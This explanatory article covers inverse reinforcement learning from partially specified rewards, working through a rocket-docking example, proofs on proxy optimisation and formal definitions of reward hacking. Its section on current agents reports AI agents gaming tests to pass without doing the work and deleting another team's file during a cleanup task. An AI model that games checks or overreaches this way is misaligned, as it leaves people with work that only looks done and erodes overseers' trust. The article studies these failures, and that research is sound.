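# Learning from partially specified rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

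## What is a partially specified reward?

A partially specified reward is a reward function that its designer has only partly written down. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score (the reward) as it can, so the reward largely determines what the program learns to do. Writing a complete reward is hard even for familiar tasks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A competent driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of pedestrians and the curb, holds a reasonable speed and avoids changing lanes too often, and a reward function for driving needs a number for each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they doubted that they could specify those numbers with any confidence. They reported that engineers often adjusted a reward by hand until the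 behaviour looked right.

Part of a reward function is often easy to write. For example, a penalty for every minute on the road takes one line of code. A designer can keep that line and have the program infer the rest from people who already do the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. It usually starts without any part of the reward, but when the reward is partially specified, it starts from the part the designer has.

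### Rewards, policies and features

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. It also has a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

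A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. Following a policy from the start produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the goal is to find an optimal policy.

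Much of the work on inferring rewards adds a simplification. It describes each state and action by a list of $k$ measurable properties, the features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

In a driving task, one feature might equal 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and its weight would determine how much a collision affects the reward. Abbeel and Ng keep every feature between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so any weights can be scaled to meet this limit.

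Linearity pays off in the expected return. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = w \cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return for any weights, even if they act quite differently.

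The linear form can express any reward if it has a separate feature for every pair of state and action. But then the learner has to find one weight for every pair, and even a toy problem can have tens of thousands of pairs. In practice, someone has to choose a short list of features.

### Inferring a reward from an expert

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of expert trajectories in an MDP whose reward is not given. The recorded trajectories are called demonstrations, and the program that infers the reward is called the learner. The method assumes that the expert acts optimally, or nearly so, for some reward. After a slight change in the environment, the reward usually still applies and the learner can use it to plan again, whereas a policy copied from the expert's actions may become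 useless.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in 2000 and noticed the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents IRL with linear rewards and gives the same warning about the all-zero reward.

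Abbeel and Ng got around the difficulty by giving up on finding the right reward. Suppose the learner has a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. Then for any weights that respect the bound,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \le \varepsilon$$

So the learner performs as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, to within $\varepsilon$, and never has to work out what that reward was. This is feature matching, a form of apprenticeship learning (learning a task from an expert's demonstrations). The algorithm runs as follows:

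1. Estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is $\varepsilon$ or less, stop.
5. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for $w$, add it to the collection and go back to step 3.

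When the loop stops, for any admissible weights, the collection contains at least one policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert. A person can look through the policies and pick one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of the individual policies, so suitable probabilities bring them close to $\mu_E$.

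Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after $O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$ rounds. They also proved that $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough for success with probability $1-\delta$. Both bounds depend on the number of features but not on the number of states.

They then tried the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced the character of all five. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. These weights are sensible, but the theory guarantees only the policy's performance.

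The guarantee also depends on the feature list. If part of the true reward cannot be expressed by any weighting of the features, the learner may fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the largest value of that residual. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is a fair description when the residual is small.

### The stated reward and the omitted part

With a partially specified reward, the quantity to infer is smaller:

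$$\text{true reward} = \text{stated reward} + \text{omitted part}$$

The stated reward is the part that the designer has written down. It is also called a partial goal, proxy, nominal reward or task reward, depending on the paper. The omitted part is whatever else the experts value. The method assumes that the experts act on the sum of the two, so any departure from the behaviour that would maximise the stated reward alone is evidence about the omitted part.

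Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, coined the name "goal completion" for this in *Goal completion: the rocket equations*, a blog post of 20 January 2016. In goal completion, a designer gives an AI a partial goal, and the AI infers the missing parts from human behaviour. Two more posts followed on 25 January and 18 February, according to Armstrong's index, *New(ish) AI control ideas*. Formal work also began that January, when Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner that watches one agent in several environments, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) then split the true reward into known and unknown parts, $Y = \theta_\star + R$, where $R$ is the known reward for the task at hand and $\theta_\star$ is the unknown part that the person brings to every task.

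In their parking example, a designer can easily reward a car for completing a parallel park, but the car can do that and still box in neighbouring cars. Courtesy towards other drivers, which this reward leaves out, belongs to $\theta_\star$.

The equation alone doesn't constrain the true reward, because the difference between any true reward and any stated reward counts as an "omitted part". A reader pointed this out in the discussion under Armstrong's first post, where the stated reward is −1 for every turn a trip takes. The reader wrote that, for all the learner can tell, the true reward contains another +2 per turn, which would turn the penalty for delay into a bonus. The learner could still work out what produced the demonstrations, but the stated reward wouldn't have helped. In this reader's view, the designer wants the stated reward to be a hint that comes close to the true reward in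 the situations people had in mind when they wrote it. Armstrong agreed and hoped to build up to this within the model.

Calling a reward "partially specified" seems to assume something about the designer as well as the equation, namely that the part the designer states is correct. That part can then be quite informative, and it need not be a goal in the everyday sense. In the second post, *Goal completion: algorithm ideas*, Armstrong suggests that a designer might state an exchange rate, such as an actuary's figure for how discomfort or injury trades off against death, when the demonstrations contain neither.

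### A rocket that must dock

The worked examples here use the rocket from Armstrong's posts, which carries a passenger to a space station. The rocket moves around a circle of 100 positions. It starts at rest, 36 positions from the station, and has to arrive with zero velocity. On each turn it moves by its current velocity and then changes that velocity by a whole number from −3 to 3. Nothing is random. Velocity also wraps around at 100, so there are 10,000 states and 70,000 state-action pairs.

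| Event | Reward | Part of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| A turn that begins before docking | −1 | stated |
| An acceleration of ±2 (the passenger is uncomfortable) | −10 | omitted |
| An acceleration of ±3 (the passenger dies) | −1000 | omitted |

After the rocket docks, its reward is zero on every turn. To put this in linear form, Armstrong gives every turn a weight of −1 and the docked state a weight of +1, so the two cancel once the rocket has docked. Dividing all four weights by 1,012 makes their absolute values sum to 1.

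The expert accelerates the rocket by 1 towards the station for six turns, covering 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 squares, and then brakes by 1 for six turns, covering 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21. That makes 36 squares in 12 turns, for a true return of −12. (Armstrong's post gives 13 turns, but six and six make 12.) No trip has a higher return, because accelerations of 1 or less cannot bring the rocket to rest at the station any sooner, and a trip with even one acceleration of ±2 has a penalty of 10 plus its number of turns, so it would have to finish in fewer than two turns to do better.

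The worked examples cap acceleration at ±2 except where ±3 is explicitly mentioned. Armstrong uses the same cap in part of the second post and throughout the third, also titled *Goal completion*. The examples also ignore discounting. With a discount factor, the gentle trip returns $-(1-\gamma^{12})/(1-\gamma)$, which approaches −12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so ignoring discounting changes little beyond the arithmetic.

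### What can be missing

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty rewards into three types. It tests nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments, training agents on each proxy and scoring them on the true reward. Some proxies are misweighted. They include the right considerations but give them the wrong relative weights, such as the weight on commute time compared with the weight on the acceleration that drives up carbon emissions. Others have the wrong scope, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The rest are ontological errors, in which the proxy measures a different quantity to capture the same concept.

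This classification groups rewards by what is wrong with them. The information the learner already has matters more when it must fill in the rest of the reward, and grouping by that information gives somewhat different categories.

The mildest case is an unknown weight on a known feature. In Armstrong's first post, a rocket flies along a straight line, and its state records whether the passenger is alive. The learner knows the full transition rule, so it can compute that an acceleration of ±3 kills the passenger. For this feature, it lacks only the weight, −1000. The state also records whether a pair of dice is still attached to the windshield, which doesn't affect the reward, so the learner must also find out which weights are zero.

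In the same post, by contrast, no variable records discomfort, and an acceleration of ±2 leaves no trace in the state except the new velocity. If the learner's feature list also has no entry for accelerations of that size, the learner has no weight to estimate and must first come up with the feature. The guarantee for feature matching is of little use here because, with acceleration capped at ±2, discomfort carries ten twelfths of the total weight in the rocket's reward. Outside toy problems, a missing feature is probably the normal case. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as inevitable that features miss some of what the expert cared about.

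Whether the passenger's discomfort is an unknown weight or a missing feature depends on the learner's list of features, not on the passenger. Adding a feature for accelerations of ±2, as Armstrong's second post does in one of its two versions, turns the same discomfort into an unknown weight.

The designer may also have left out a prohibition, a limit on behaviour that holds however much reward breaking it would bring. Work on constraint inference tries to recover such limits from demonstrations. A large penalty can have the same effect, as it does on the circular track, where no saving on a 12-turn trip could offset a penalty of 1,000. On the straight track, Armstrong had to keep the station within 250,000 squares to get this effect. The gentle trip then takes at most 1,000 turns, so killing the passenger never increases the total reward. Armstrong remarked that for much greater distances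 constant accelerations of ±3 would be optimal, so even the "true" reward did not fully express what was wanted. Over $S$ squares, the gentle trip takes about $2\sqrt{S}$ turns and the lethal one about $2\sqrt{S/3}$, and in that version the penalty for death applies only once. The lethal trip therefore earns more reward beyond roughly 1.4 million squares, where it saves more than 1,000 turns, whereas a rule against killing the passenger would hold at any distance.

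## What does a learner do when it maximises only the stated reward?

A learner that knows only the rocket's penalty of −1 per turn looks for the trip with the fewest turns. With acceleration capped at ±2, that trip takes nine turns. In eight turns, the rocket gets furthest by speeding up by 2 for four turns and braking by 2 for four. Its velocities are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 6, 4 and 2, which add up to 32 squares, four short of the station. A ninth turn raises the limit to 40 squares.

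The rocket needs only 36 of those 40 squares, so sixteen different nine-turn trips are possible. *Goal completion* describes one of them: accelerate by 2 for two turns, coast for one, accelerate by 2 for two more, then brake by 2 for four. The paper calls this the only optimal policy for the stated reward, but the other fifteen trips do just as well. Two of the sixteen use only five accelerations of ±2, the fewest of any. One of these two changes the velocity by 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, −1, −2, −2 and −2 in turn.

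| Accelerations of ±2 | Nine-turn trips | Stated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | −9 | −59 |
| 6 | 6 | −9 | −69 |
| 7 | 6 | −9 | −79 |
| 8 | 2 | −9 | −89 |

All sixteen trips have the same stated return, so maximising it doesn't favour the gentler ones. If the learner picks one at random, its true return averages −74. The gentle 12-turn trip returns −12 on both measures. Taking one of the sixteen instead saves three turns, which raises the stated return by 3 but lowers the true return by between 47 and 77.

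Each turn saved lowers the best true return available, even for trips of intermediate length. An eleven-turn trip needs two accelerations of ±2, which gives a true return of −31, and a ten-turn trip needs at least three, which gives at best −40. The learner models the physics correctly throughout, and a better planner would find the same nine-turn trips.

### When the loss has no limit

The rocket's loss is limited because a nine-turn trip can include at most eight uncomfortable accelerations. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when the loss from maximising an incomplete objective has no limit.

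In this model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes that a person values. The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same resources. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The designer gives a robot a proxy (here called the stated reward) that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, within the constraint, to make the proxy as high as possible.

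If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This may be harmless if the lowest values are tolerable.

The main theorem says when it is not harmless. Pick any level of utility $u$, however low. Optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility to $u$ or below if two conditions hold:

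- For every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. How low it must be depends on $u$.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those the person would accept, meaning the possible states with utility of at least $u$. Such a state exists because the acceptable set is compact. From there, the robot can always increase the proxy further by slightly lowering an attribute missing from the proxy and raising one included in it. If it keeps optimising, it must therefore leave the acceptable set for good, or at least keep leaving it if the proxy's value never settles. The floor matters because the robot needs room to lower the missing attribute.

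An example with two attributes shows why the theorem needs the set of acceptable states to be compact. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ share a budget, $x + y \le 0$, that both start at 0, and that the proxy is $x$ alone. The robot lowers $y$ to its floor and raises $x$ by the same amount. If the person's utility is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, it starts at −2 and falls to about −148 with a floor of −5, or about −22,000 with a floor of −10. But if utility is $x + y$, it stays at 0 however low the floor is. In this second case, the acceptable states form an unbounded strip along the line $x + y = 0$, so the set isn't compact and the theorem doesn't apply.

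The two utilities differ in how the trade-off changes along the way. With the exponential, each extra unit of $x$ is worth less than the one before and each lost unit of $y$ hurts more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's sensitivity, $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\big/\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$, which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. They prove that the compactness condition holds if:

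- $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows, and tends to zero.
- Each $\partial C/\partial s_i$ stays above some positive constant.

The general result also requires compactness. Without it, one can construct a proxy and a path along which the robot fully optimises that proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

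Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The best possible utility is 20, with every attribute at 5. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, so a robot that maximises it raises both to about 7.1 and cuts the others to zero. As it does so, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls to about 14.1. The loss is limited because a negative attribute counts towards the limit of 100 just as a positive one does, so the robot gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

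### Remedies, and where the model stops applying

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing the missing attributes. If the proxy equals the person's utility with those attributes held at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. In the rocket example, the robot would have to keep the number of uncomfortable accelerations at zero, and it would then choose the gentle trip by maximising the stated reward alone. But someone has to tell the robot which attributes to leave unchanged, and a designer cannot specify an attribute they have overlooked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that preventing these changes robustly will remain hard.

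Suppose the person can also replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could give up a huge amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the person's safest move is to switch it off at once. It can help with an efficient robot, which lowers a missing attribute only when the proxy gains from the freed resources. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy close to the current state is also a gain in utility. The person must update the proxy before any missing attribute becomes as sensitive as those in the proxy, because the guarantee no longer holds after that.

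Combining the remedies makes the process converge to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. This requires the person to know, at every step, how much each attribute matters at the margin, which is much of the information missing from a partially specified reward.

The recommender's utility rose before it fell, so stopping early can also help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on limiting optimisation power.

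The loss is bounded in the usual setting for inverse reinforcement learning. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, as in Abbeel and Ng's model, the discounted returns of any two policies differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Within that limit, the loss can still be as large as the problem allows.

The model also assumes that attributes compete. Gentle acceleration might both save fuel and spare the passenger, in which case a proxy that included fuel would happen to protect the passenger too. The model covers proxies that leave things out, but not proxies that reward something the person doesn't want for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that this second kind of proxy can also go badly wrong. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward but then leaves the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy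 gives even a small reward for holding a means to the goal, a policy that maximises average proxy reward keeps holding the means and never reaches the goal.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking is the usual name for doing well on a proxy and badly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

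$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the return on the proxy, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but lowers the true return. The rocket's two rewards are hackable because replacing the gentle trip with Armstrong's nine-turn trip raises the stated return from −12 to −9 but lowers the true return from −12 to −89.

A small error in a proxy reward can make it hackable. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable. If the proxy leaves out the bedroom too, the robot prefers a clean attic, truly worth 1, to a clean bedroom and kitchen, together worth 2. Counting all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5, above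 cleaning the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that omissions are safe when everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. The rocket example breaks this rule badly, since one uncomfortable acceleration matters as much as ten turns.

The robot in the cleaning example has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one gives every policy the same expected return. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions point in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and a learner with every policy available can make that change. Limiting the learner to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent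 this.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) concludes that rewards learned by methods such as inverse reinforcement learning may be better used as aids to policy learning than as objectives to optimise. The paper also acknowledges that its definition of hackability is conservative. A proxy reward and a true reward count as a hackable pair if any switch from one policy to another would raise the expected proxy return and lower the expected true return, even if no training process would ever make that switch.

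Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this too strict for practical use. They argue that designers have some ordinary behaviour in mind when they choose a proxy, and that the proxy should be judged against that behaviour. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

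The average is over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by discounted frequency, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are each reward's mean and standard deviation under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy had. This definition excludes proxies that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and makes the base policy's true return the threshold for a bad outcome.

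With the gentle trip as the base policy, the rocket's stated and true rewards agree on every turn, so their correlation is 1. Optimising the stated reward still cuts the true return from −12 to −59 or lower. The correlation reflects only the actions that the base policy takes, and careful experts avoid exactly the actions that the stated reward fails to penalise. Whether a trip counts as hacking also depends on the base policy. If the base policy were Armstrong's nine-turn trip, whose true return is −89, no nine-turn trip would count as hacking, because none has a lower true return.

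Laidlaw and colleagues also use the base policy for protection. They penalise the learner when its visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's, which is a simple form of cautious planning.

### What trained agents do

The rocket's planner finds an exact optimum, but in practice agents are trained and may not reach one. The table gives one proxy from each of the four simulated settings in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

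| Setting | What the proxy leaves out | What the trained policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Time lost by cars waiting to merge; the proxy uses average speed instead of commute time | Larger models stop their own cars on the ramp, so traffic on the highway never slows to let them in |
| Pandemic policy | The political cost of restrictions | Larger models tighten restrictions early, while intensive-care use is still low |
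| Insulin dosing | The cost of treatment; the proxy measures health risk | Larger models lower the risk but give so much more insulin that treatment costs more overall |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | The game score; the proxy rewards staying alive and shooting little | Larger models fly better, survive longer and also score more, though some agents use a bug that halts the plane |

In the traffic case, the highway has far more cars than the ramp, so stopping a few cars on the ramp raises the average speed. The passengers in the stopped cars stay stuck, and the average commute gets longer.

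In the insulin case, the true reward depends on whose preferences it represents. Pan and colleagues define it for a patient with little money, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. A patient who can easily afford the insulin might prefer the policy trained on the proxy.

The learner did well on Riverraid because surviving longer takes the plane past more checkpoints, which earn points. The proxy and the score therefore rose together, which the competing attributes in the theorem cannot do.

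As models grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Underweighting lane changes in traffic caused a drop, but underweighting acceleration did not, and neither did underweighting health in the pandemic simulation. It would have been hard to predict from the reward functions alone which proxies would fail.

### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. Larger networks generally scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to different behaviour. In the traffic setting, a small model merges and slows the other cars slightly, but a large one doesn't merge at all, and the small model's results show no sign of the change.

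Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infections gave the pandemic agent better information but slightly lowered its true reward. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

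The rocket follows the same pattern as its range of actions widens. If it can accelerate by at most 1, maximising the stated reward leads to the gentle trip, and the stated and true returns are both −12. At ±2, the stated return rises to −9 and the true return falls to between −59 and −89. At ±3, the best trip under the stated reward takes seven turns, with three at +3, one coasting and three at −3. The stated return is then −7 and the true return is −6,007. The stated reward is harmless for the weakest rocket, so a test on that rocket would not reveal what the reward omits.

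Checking whether the proxy and true rewards are correlated would not reliably catch the problem either. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each agent they checked, both early in training and when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was positive in most cases of reward hacking, although it had weakened by the later point. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted model, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one of the five tasks. These simulations have since become a standard test for attempts to fix a faulty reward, including the reward repair method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025).

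### Cheating by current AI agents

Today's AI agents also sometimes pass a test without achieving its purpose, and how often they do so varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The request left out the other team's needs, much as the rocket's stated reward leaves out the passenger's comfort. Instructions also affect whether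 agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models and told some agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% of those agents cheated.

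## What can demonstrations of one task say about the omitted part?

The expert takes 12 turns to dock, while a learner that maximises the stated reward takes nine. The learner can infer how bad an acceleration of ±2 must be to make the three extra turns worthwhile. Suppose the learner has every feature, including one for accelerations of ±2, and the designer has specified a penalty of 1 per turn. The only missing part of the reward is the penalty for each acceleration of ±2, called $p$ here.

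### Bounds from the trips the expert passed over

The expert acts on the true reward, so no other trip can have a higher total reward. Three trips matter when acceleration is capped at ±2.

| Turns | Accelerations of ±2 | Total cost | What the expert's 12-turn trip implies | Cheapest trip when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | $12$ | – | $p \ge 2/3$ |
| 10 | 3 | $10 + 3p$ | $p \ge 2/3$ | $1/2 \le p \le 2/3$ |
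| 9 | 5 | $9 + 5p$ | $p \ge 3/5$ | $p \le 1/2$ |

One ten-turn trip covers 36 squares at velocities of 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, then stops. It accelerates by 2 on the first two turns and brakes by 2 on the last. The best 11-turn trip has a cost of $11 + 2p$, which is never the lowest of the four.

The ten-turn trip gives the strongest bound, so the learner can conclude that $p$ is at least 2/3. The true value is 10, fifteen times as large. The demonstration sets no upper limit on $p$, because raising $p$ only makes the alternatives worse. If the expert had flown the ten-turn trip instead, the learner could have narrowed $p$ to between 1/2 and 2/3.

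The learner can find this bound without listing every trip. It starts with $p = 0$ and plans a trip of its own, say nine turns with five accelerations of ±2. That trip beats the expert's unless $p$ is at least 3/5, so the learner raises $p$ to 3/5 and plans again. The best trip now takes ten turns and has a total penalty of 11.8, so $p$ has to rise to 2/3. At that value no trip beats the expert's, and the search ends. In *Goal completion*, Armstrong calls the case with known features trivial in much this sense. The learner runs the usual algorithm and holds the stated weights fixed.

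The same reasoning works for any number of features. Split the weights into the stated ones, $w_s$, and the unknown ones, $w_o$, and split the feature expectations in the same way. Then every alternative policy $\pi$ gives an inequality:

$$w_o\cdot(\mu_o^E-\mu_o^\pi)\;\ge\;w_s\cdot(\mu_s^\pi-\mu_s^E)$$

The left-hand side is what the alternative would lose on the omitted part, and the right-hand side is what it would gain on the stated reward. For the ten-turn trip, the loss is $3p$ and the gain is 2.

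Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with single actions instead of whole trips. Whenever the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, every other action $b$ gives the inequality

$$w\cdot(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,b)})\ge 0$$

where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking $a$ in $s$ and following the expert's policy from then on. Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a plane. If the learner knows what the expert would do in every state, the weights that satisfy all the inequalities are exactly those that make the expert's policy optimal.

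A single trajectory gives the learner these inequalities only for the states along it, and they can be weak. If the rocket accelerates by 2 once and then flies gently, the trip still takes at least 12 turns, which shows only that $p \ge 0$. The bound of 2/3 comes from a trip that departs from the expert's behaviour three times.

What a demonstration reveals also depends on where it starts. Brown and Niekum give an example with a grid of six cells, some white and one grey. One optimal demonstration shows that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equal. A demonstration that starts in the top right corner, where the expert's path avoids the grey cell, is as informative as the whole policy. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), which is about teaching people the weights behind a policy,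 has a case much like the rocket's, in which a demonstration puts a lower bound on the penalty for mud.

### Where the bound is too weak

Any value of $p$ above 2/3 makes the learner copy the expert on this trip. Suppose the learner settles on 0.7 and the station is then 35 squares away instead of 36. A gentle trip still takes 12 turns, but a rocket that accelerates by 2 on its first turn and by ±1 after that can now arrive in 11. The learner takes the faster trip because it expects a return of −11.7, but the true return is −21, compared with −12 for the gentle trip.

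A learner that settles on a value above 1 will not make this mistake at any distance. Armstrong's proof in the first *Goal completion* post shows that replacing an acceleration of ±2 with two of ±1 adds at most one turn to the trip, so the delay from avoiding the discomfort never lowers the reward by more than 1.

But the cost of delay can change too. If each turn costs 5, the expert still flies gently, taking 12 turns for a total cost of 60. A learner that estimates $p = 2$ prefers the nine-turn trip, which has an estimated cost of 55 but a true cost of 95. Overestimating $p$ also causes errors, though smaller ones in this example. If each turn costs 30, the expert takes nine turns at a true cost of 320, while a learner that estimates $p = 1000$ takes 12 turns at a cost of 360.

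Watching more trips on the same track doesn't help, because the expert makes the same trip every time. Asking the expert to compare trips might help. Suppose the expert says that a gentle trip that dawdles for 40 turns is better than the nine-turn trip, but that the nine-turn trip is better than a gentle one that dawdles for 70. Then $9 + 5p$ lies between 40 and 70, so $p$ lies between 6.2 and 12.2. Neither dawdling trip is optimal, so no demonstration would have included either of them.

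Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind narrow the possible weights more than unlimited demonstrations from the same environment. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations did better in their small grid, because one demonstration rules out many alternatives at once while a comparison gives a single inequality.

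They also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. This happens when all the trajectories possible in that environment are the same in some respect that matters in other environments. For example, feedback on a rocket whose acceleration is capped at ±2 cannot reveal the penalty for an acceleration of ±3.

### Discomfort and death

Raising the cap to ±3 doesn't solve this problem, because the expert never accelerates by ±3 either. Let $q$ be the unknown penalty for accelerating by ±3. The strongest bound on $q$ comes from a nine-turn trip that changes the velocity by 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1 and −3. It covers 36 squares and costs $9 + 2q$, so $q$ must be at least 3/2.

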